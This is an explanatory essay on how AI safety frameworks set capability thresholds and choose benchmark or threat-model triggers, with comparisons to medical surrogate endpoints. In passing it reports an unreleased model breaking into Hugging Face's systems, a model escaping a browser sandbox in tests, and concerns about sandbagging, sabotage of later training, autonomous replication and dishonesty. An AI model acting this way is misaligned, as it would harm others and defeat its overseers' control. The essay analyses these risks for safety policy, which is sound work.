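# Benchmark Scores and Threat Models as Triggers in AI Safety Frameworks

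## What is a capability threshold, and what does its trigger have to do?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have started to require them of large developers, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it rewrote its own policy.

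The frameworks mostly concern severe harms that have not yet happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to make. Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may therefore entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma.

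Developers have tried to avoid the dilemma with if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as sceptics who never expect them, because the sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing.

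The standard example of a capability threshold concerns chemical and biological weapons. A trained person on a modest budget can make some of these weapons, but few people have the training, and very few of those want to use it that way. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would weaken this protection by making expert advice available to anyone with access to the model. Developers therefore commit to applying safeguards against misuse and theft if a model can significantly help a novice make a known weapon of this sort. Safeguards against misuse include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Safeguards against theft protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so safeguards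 against misuse do little if the weights are stolen.

### Threshold, trigger and response

An if-then commitment has three parts, which discussions of AI safety often confuse. The capability threshold is the ability people fear, which here is giving a novice significant help with a weapon. The trigger is the evidence that makes the developer treat the threshold as crossed. The response is the set of safeguards that then apply. A pass mark on a biology exam, for instance, belongs to the trigger, because the worry is what else a model that passes may be able to do.

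A developer can apply the safeguards tied to a threshold without knowing whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards designed with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in mind. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had not concluded that the model needed them. Under its policy at the time, the stricter safeguards also applied when the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and this was the trigger for Claude Opus 4. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said, "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out." Bengio and colleagues report that other developers also added safeguards to new models that year after tests could not rule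 out meaningful help to novices.

A framework can also have a clear threshold and no fixed trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the feared abilities at some length but says the company cannot yet specify in highly specific detail, in advance, which tests will determine whether a model has them.

A capability threshold is a stand-in for risk, which is what ultimately matters. Risk means how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, which is the main reason developers base their thresholds on capability. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety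 Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, notes that AI has no such history. The brief also considers the computing power used in training, which is simple to measure but a poor guide, since better algorithms can produce a capable model with less of it.

Capability lies between the evidence a developer can collect and the harm it wants to prevent. A developer using a capability threshold therefore has to make two inferences, from the evidence to what the model can do, and from what the model can do to the harm it could cause. Either inference can be wrong. The second depends partly on conditions outside the model, since the same model is less dangerous if suppliers of synthetic DNA check their customers.

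### Evidence about an ability that nobody can test

One experiment would settle whether a model helps untrained people make and release a weapon, but nobody could run it. Researchers would recruit capable people without relevant training, give them money, time and basic equipment, and tell them to make and release a weapon. Half would use the model, and the other half would have only search engines and textbooks. The researchers would then count the successes in each group. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment of this kind to explain what the real tests approximate.

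It would measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated baseline. In a hypothetical example, if 5 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone and 15 in 100 with the model, the uplift would be ten percentage points, or a tripling. Uplift depends on the baseline as well as the model. According to METR, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Comparing the same model with last year's chatbots would give a smaller uplift.

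An uplift trial compares how people with and without access to a model perform on a safe task. Volunteers might work in a laboratory with a harmless microbe that poses the same practical difficulties as a dangerous one. Researchers can also have a human expert answer participants' questions over chat in place of the model, to learn at which steps advice helps most. Such studies are slow and expensive, and most testing is much simpler. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that a developer can check whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, but not whether an amateur with AI could build a bioweapon.

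Simple tests of this kind work as rule-out tests. They measure an ability that the danger requires, so failing them is evidence of safety. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is very unlikely to coach a novice through growing one. Passing proves little, because the novice may struggle with handling cells or noticing that a step has failed, and a model that answers every question may still be no help with those problems.

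The argument from failure also depends on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's full ability during testing. A model that fails with a careless prompt might pass with a better one, with extra training or with access to tools, and a determined attacker would try all of these. A test can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may pass by having seen the answers in its training data.

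Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in their scores. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the gap is too small to distinguish from noise and scores are close to the highest observed. By its index, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. A safety test can lose its use even earlier, because once models score above the level that the developer had taken as reassuring, the test can no longer rule anything out, even if it still ranks the models well.

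Holden Karnofsky anticipated this difficulty in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He proposed that every threshold come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, because success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But no practical test would be left to show that it lacked the ability, so Karnofsky argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

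### Two grounds for a trigger

One candidate for a trigger is a benchmark correlate, a test score that tends to rise with danger but does not measure it. Models that know more virology are probably more help to someone growing a virus, so a developer might use a virology score to judge that danger, much as a doctor uses blood pressure to judge the risk of a stroke. How far the developer can trust the score depends on whether it and the danger keep rising together.

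The other candidate is a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. It covers laboratories, attackers and supply chains as much as software. The developer starts from the attack, looks for the step that most limits an actor's chance of success, and asks whether the model gets people past it. High scores on anything else matter little. This approach is often called mechanistic because it relies on understanding how the harm comes about. It does not require "mechanistic interpretability", which means working out what goes on inside a neural network.

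Existing frameworks use both threat models and benchmark scores. METR found that threat models inform where companies set their thresholds, and that most companies then compare those thresholds with the results of model evaluations. A company can therefore base its threshold on a careful account of how a model could cause harm, but decide whether a model has crossed it using a score only loosely related to that account.

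### What a good trigger would do

To do its job in a framework, a trigger should track the danger, give warning in time, produce a result that is hard to dispute, and be practical for a developer to run as often as it releases models.

A test tracks the danger if its result changes when, and only when, the danger changes. A test that every new model passes does not do this, and neither does one that a model can pass by memorising answers.

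Developers need advance warning because strong safeguards can take a long time to build and models are tested only at intervals. Between tests, a model may improve or users may find better ways of prompting it. Developers usually allow for this with a safety buffer, setting the pass mark so that a model reaches it before reaching the real threshold. Anthropic's early policy set this buffer at a factor of six in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be.

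A threshold should be specific enough that its result is hard to dispute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that several evaluators with the same resources be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. But Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company could respond to this uncertainty by adding safeguards to its own models. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and ambiguous results were of little use for that.

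A trigger also has to be testable quickly enough to keep up with new models. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve the ambiguity about biology, but reported that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. However, it also lengthened the interval between its required comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter cycle left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods.

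These demands conflict. A multiple-choice test is quick, and two evaluators who run it the same way should get similar scores, but the scores are little guide to danger once models do well. A laboratory trial with novices comes much closer to testing the feared harm, but newer models may have overtaken the one tested by the time the results are ready.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Any trigger will sometimes be wrong. If it misses a dangerous capability, the developer releases the model without adequate safeguards. If it raises a false alarm, the developer restricts a model that would not have caused serious harm.

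Most of the harm from a missed danger falls on the public. Karnofsky looked for thresholds where the damage to society could plausibly exceed $10 billion or even $100 billion, and the victims need never have used the model or heard of the company. False alarms use up the developer's computing power and staff time and lose it customers. They also harm users, such as a biologist whose legitimate question a classifier blocks, and everyone who would have benefited from a model that arrives late. Karnofsky also worries, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his personal account of Anthropic's rewritten policy, that a company which halted its work because of uncertain evidence would mostly look as if it were crying wolf.

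The strength of evidence required for a trigger should depend on these costs. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the benefits that people forgo. By this test, safeguards are worth having when *p* × *r* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *D* is the expected damage if it does and nobody restrains it, *r* is the share of that damage the safeguards would prevent, and *C* is their cost. Equivalently, *p* must be greater than *C* / (*r* × *D*). If, for illustration, *D* is $10 billion and safeguards costing $50 million would prevent half of it, they are justified when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 per cent. For a long pause that prevents the same share of damage but costs $2 billion, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. Nobody knows the true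 values, and reasonable people will disagree widely about *D*, but the conclusion that weak evidence can justify only cheap responses is fairly robust.

That partly explains why Anthropic accepted a possible false alarm in 2025, when the safeguards were manageable, and found the next thresholds much harder. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of them could have forced the company to slow or pause development unilaterally. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. The developer runs and interprets the tests and bears the consequences of a false alarm, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on others.

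Anthropic removed the pause commitment in February 2026 and kept its existing safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list the perverse incentive among the company's reasons for the change. They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company may judge a model more honestly when it has less to lose from admitting the model is dangerous, but that admission also obliges it to do less about the danger.

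## How do AI companies set their thresholds and tests?

Most companies base their thresholds on threat models, but thresholds can be defined in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on thresholds distinguishes four kinds, based on the compute used to train a model, the model's capabilities, the risk it creates and the outcomes it could lead to.

A developer can check a compute threshold before training starts, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. A risk threshold might be a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to an attack killing thousands. This is much closer to what the public cares about, but the probability is very hard to estimate. An outcome threshold names a harm that a model must not make possible, such as an amateur releasing a known pathogen. People can agree that this would be terrible without agreeing on any probabilities. But a developer deciding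 whether to release a model has to predict whether it would make the harm possible, which takes assumptions about attackers and defences as well as the model. With a capability threshold, the developer still has to decide which abilities matter and how much of each is too much.

AI companies mostly call their thresholds capability thresholds but include a harmful outcome in the definition, so testing the model alone can rarely show whether it has crossed one.

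### How four companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known biological weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and last set them out in full in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) started from catastrophic outcomes the company wanted to prevent, and described threat scenarios that could lead to each. The frameworks can be compared most directly on known biological weapons.

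| Company | Who would get the help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploy it |
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
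| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Give enough uplift in reference scenarios to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | People with low or moderate skills | Give significant uplift towards a threat scenario (High), or uniquely enable someone to carry it out (Critical) |

All four definitions are causal. Each specifies an attacker and a kind of help, and none mentions a test score. But a model could meet one definition without meeting another. Anthropic's threshold covers both making and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's covers only making one. A model that could coach a novice through growing a pathogen, but couldn't help with spreading it, might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's definition includes expected harm, which makes it close to a risk threshold, so judging a model against it means accounting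 for how many people would attempt an attack and how well society could respond.

The companies differ more on novel weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous. It also reaches this level if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's threshold assumes that the attackers lack the expert. A model reaches it if it could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and deploy a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. OpenAI would need to test how much a model adds to an expert's abilities, while Anthropic would need to test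 how well it substitutes for an expert, and an experiment designed for one purpose might not serve the other.

OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's current policy has none specifically for them. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

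Both companies also worry about AI that speeds up AI research, because it could bring every other danger sooner. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one. A company can test an agent before research has sped up much, but it can measure several months of rapid progress only afterward.

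There are also two ways to cross Anthropic's equivalent threshold. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress reaches double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

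In 2026, Anthropic reworded both this threshold and the one for novel weapons. In November, it decided it had met the research threshold because of what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends little on capability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Anthropic worries that such systems could commit sabotage, for example by manipulating the training of later models, and so make a global catastrophe more likely. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, which would not change the model's capabilities or its benchmark scores.

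### Testing a causal threshold with proxies

OpenAI is unusually explicit about which dangers need thresholds. It must be able to describe a causal path from the model to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with older tools. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to find or build tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

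That last criterion ties the threat model to a benchmark correlate. This is sensible, because a threshold that nobody can test has little practical use. But it also means that a plausible and severe danger can have no threshold because the tests for it are poor. OpenAI puts such dangers in separate "research categories", which include models deliberately underperforming in safety tests. The company proposes either to test in ways that overcome this underperformance or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

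OpenAI also wants tests that it can run often. It argues that frequent releases call for evaluations that scale, with occasional "deeper dives" to check that the quicker tests still measure what they should. How well this works depends on how often OpenAI does the deeper studies, and whether it changes its decision when their results disagree with those of the quicker tests.

OpenAI's judgement of Astra, a model it was preparing for release in 2026, is an example of this inference. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

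OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known software flaws. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, which made the score less informative, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than the company's previous model, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control.

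The expert-led tests match the threshold's wording much more closely than the benchmark does, because OpenAI's definition requires previously unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. Still, the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples are a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to generalise from them. That seems reasonable for a model that can attack two such difficult targets, but it is a judgement, and no pass mark in the framework required it.

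OpenAI also used judgement in its response. Under the framework, it was meant to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Separately, it paused certain training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. OpenAI had said 11 days after the first assessment of Astra that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought the document no longer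 fitted the systems it was building.

Outsiders had already criticised how much the 2025 version left open. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but raises concerns about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks. It also objects that OpenAI generally does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. A threshold that defines the danger precisely can still commit a company to very little if the company can choose the standard of proof.

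### Putting the pass mark in the policy

Two companies instead wrote benchmark scores into their policies. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, chose LiveCodeBench for its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024. LiveCodeBench is a collection of problems from programming competitions. If a Magic model scored above 50 per cent at the end of a training run, the company would adopt a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, along with planned safeguards, before substantial further development or public release.

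Magic set its threshold at 50 per cent on competition problems because the best public models then scored a little below that, so a higher score would suggest that its own model was more capable than they were. Magic did not think that competition problems were dangerous, but used the score to trigger closer scrutiny. It also kept private programming benchmarks with undisclosed cut-offs as an alternative trigger.

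The 50 per cent threshold was soon out of date. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, scored about 66 per cent on LiveCodeBench in January 2025. The benchmark adds new problems over time, so scores from different periods are not strictly comparable, but 50 per cent clearly no longer marked the frontier. Any competitive coding model would pass it today. The cut-off could still require a company that had done no dangerous-capability testing to start, but passing it no longer shows that a model is unusually capable.

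In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, based its thresholds on how its models behave. To limit misuse, it required them to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe.

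These rules are precise, and anyone with the same queries and access could check them, but they do not measure how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. A weak model and a very capable one could both answer 4 per cent of restricted queries, but the capable model's answers would be much more useful to an attacker. A determined attacker can also keep rephrasing a request until one version succeeds. The MASK limit is even less closely connected to the feared harm. Lying in a benchmark conversation may well be related to deceiving developers about something important, but xAI did not explain why a rate of 49 per cent would be acceptable and 51 per cent would not.

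With fixed numbers, a company cannot easily explain away a result it dislikes. Anthropic similarly hoped at first to decide on its tests in advance, and its later revisions are the best record of why this proved difficult.

### What Anthropic learned from revising its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, relied on tests that the company would specify in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic instead began requiring an affirmative case, an argument from all the available evidence that a model is far enough below a threshold. It explained in the policy's changelog that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or raise an alarm well before a model reached the ability that mattered, and that the most accurate tests changed so often that getting board approval for each one had become impractical.

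The revision shifted the burden of proof to the company, which had to make an affirmative case that its evidence was good enough. Under a fixed test, a model that scores below the pass mark is cleared even if the test has turned out to be a bad one. Claude Opus 4 received its stricter safeguards under the affirmative-case rule, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

The old tests may have been less fixed than this history suggests. One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the earlier policy did not specify any evaluation in full detail either, and did not imply that Anthropic would design the tests before it trained a model.

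Anthropic's review of the first year supports the view that a written procedure is hard to follow exactly. The company finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the promised safety buffer. The most worrying lapse was that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

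In the same revision, Anthropic demoted its threshold for autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to survive on its own by copying itself to other computers, acquiring money and computing power, and adapting when people try to stop it. Under the 2023 policy, a model that reached a certain level of this ability would have required stronger safeguards. Since October 2024, the threshold has been only a checkpoint, which prompts further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, but on reflection it did not think a model at the chosen level would need the stronger safeguards.

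The original threshold was a reasonable precaution when so little was known. But Anthropic had chosen an alarming ability before working out how it would lead to harm, so it had no good way to decide where to set the threshold. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had been tracking replication as part of a broader category called model autonomy, and moved replication to its research categories because the threat model was not mature enough. It kept thresholds for self-improvement, where it thought it had identified a plausible path to severe harm.

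Anthropic then moved further from specifying tests in advance. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of safeguards by the time it developed models at the current level. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in groups that match numbered safety levels. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic asks developers for strong arguments that a threatened harm is unlikely, and lets them choose the tests and many of the safeguards.

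In Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, the argument about misaligned AI rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that harm from unknown but widespread misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. A separate claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Test results support individual claims, and a reader can reject one claim without rejecting all the evidence. This makes the reasoning much easier to examine than a single score, but a company can also give itself the benefit of the doubt in many more places.

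An affirmative case also becomes harder to make as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out increasingly required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to publishing a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did some of the work that the threshold would have required without first having to settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

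Anthropic acknowledges that a drawback of its flexible approach is that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is for outside bodies to decide whether developers' arguments are adequate, probably backed by regulation. For now, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report, and at least 200 employees see an unredacted version. Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review in other cases.

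### Tolerance for risk and the law

A company should base its thresholds on how much risk it considers acceptable. If it would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a major attack, it could in principle work backwards to how much help from its model would create that chance. Without such a figure, the company will find it hard to explain why a threshold refers to "significant" help and what counts as significant.

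In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had stated a quantitative tolerance for risk, so their thresholds were not tied to one.

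The scores measure what companies had written down, and a company may manage risks better or worse than its documents suggest. The criteria also require more precision than AI developers may be able to provide honestly. But even a rough risk tolerance would be useful, because critics could then debate whether the threshold is consistent with it.

Williams and Freund note that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the new legal requirements, which have kept much of the frameworks' flexibility. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they use the results to decide on safeguards. The law does not set the capability thresholds or choose the tests. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious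 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for the main dangers. They choose where the tiers lie, but must base them at least partly on model capabilities and include at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards.

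Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies are the easiest to compare, keep their legal obligations somewhat separate from their own thresholds. Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act and depends on legal compute thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework does not, and the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe damage starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times the figure in California's law.

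## When is a correlated benchmark score a sound stand-in for danger?

A benchmark score is a sound stand-in for danger if two models with the same score are about equally dangerous, however their developers made them. A correlation across past models does not guarantee this, because the next model may differ from them in ways the test does not measure. Doctors and safety engineers have relied on stand-in measures for decades, and people have died when those measures were misleading.

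### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Chronic kidney disease can take 10 to 20 years to reach the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as dialysis. A trial of a treatment can finish much sooner if it instead measures a surrogate endpoint, such as how quickly the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood. AI developers have an even stronger reason to use surrogates, because they want to act before anyone has used a model to cause a catastrophe.

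The irregular heartbeat failed badly as a surrogate. People with frequent irregular beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested this. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so by the surrogate measure the treatment worked for everyone in the trial. Researchers then randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, against 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The researchers stopped using both drugs because of the excess deaths, which they could not explain.

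The doctors had both a correlation and a plausible causal explanation, which was that irregular heartbeats led to fatal ones. So the trial is a warning about untested threat models as well as untested correlations.

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, arguing that a surrogate should capture any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* breaks this into four conditions. The first three are that the treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, and the surrogate predicts the outcome. The fourth is more demanding, because once a patient's surrogate result is known, the treatment they received must not help predict the outcome any further. If *Y* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, then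 P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*). The heart drugs failed this condition. They suppressed irregular beats, yet more of the patients taking them died, so they must have affected survival in some way that the heartbeat measure did not reflect.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows with a graph that even a perfect correlation is not enough to make a measurement a sound surrogate. In its example, the surrogate predicts the outcome exactly within both the treated and untreated groups, but treated patients do worse at any given level of the surrogate. A treatment can then improve the surrogate while making the outcome worse. Hormone replacement therapy seems to be a real case. It lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that the therapy increased cardiac events. Statins lower both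 cholesterol and deaths, so whether cholesterol is a good surrogate depends on the class of drug.

A new way of building AI models is the equivalent of a new treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger of every older model was 0.2 times its test score. Developers then train models to use software tools, and the danger of every new model is 0.5 times its score. An old model that scores 60 has a danger of 12, and a new one that scores 40 has a danger of 20. Score and danger correlate perfectly within each generation, but anyone who judged these two models by their scores would pick the wrong one as more dangerous. This possibility is realistic enough that Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, advises that new abilities such as computer use or extended reasoning may need separate tests, even if the model looks less capable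 on traditional benchmarks.

According to *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, Prentice's condition ensures that a treatment that changes the outcome also changes the surrogate. An unchanged surrogate is therefore good evidence that the outcome did not change, but a changed surrogate is weaker evidence that it did, because the outcome may have stayed the same.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of evidence that a surrogate is good. The weakest is biological plausibility. The next is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients. The strongest is a comparison of many randomised trials showing that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The rate at which kidney function declines has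 this strongest kind of evidence. Across 66 trials, a treatment's effect on that rate accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in its effect on serious kidney outcomes.

Developers can't check an AI benchmark against a catastrophe that has never happened. At best, they can check it against a more realistic experiment, such as an uplift trial, which is itself a stand-in for the catastrophe.

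Medicine often falls short of its own standard too. Emory University reported that researchers found no published meta-analysis linking 22 of 37 surrogate markers to any clinical outcome, though the US drug regulator accepts all 37 in trials for chronic diseases. Regulators have sometimes had good reason not to wait for such evidence. They approved the first wave of antiviral drugs for AIDS because the drugs raised counts of a type of immune cell, when patients had few other options. A developer can similarly justify acting on an unvalidated benchmark if waiting would be dangerous, but it should expect some of its decisions to be wrong.

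### Injury rates at Texas City

Capability benchmarks are meant to be what safety engineers call leading indicators, which measure conditions that tend to come before harm, such as the number of overdue safety valve inspections. Lagging indicators count harms that have already happened, such as the number of workers injured last year.

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent record on personal injuries, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. Shortly afterward, an explosion during the start-up of a process unit killed 15 people and injured 180.

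The injury record was accurate, but it measured a different hazard. Most workplace injuries come from everyday accidents such as falls, and a company can reduce them with protective equipment and careful habits. Refinery explosions happen when equipment fails to contain flammable material or operators lose control of a process. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

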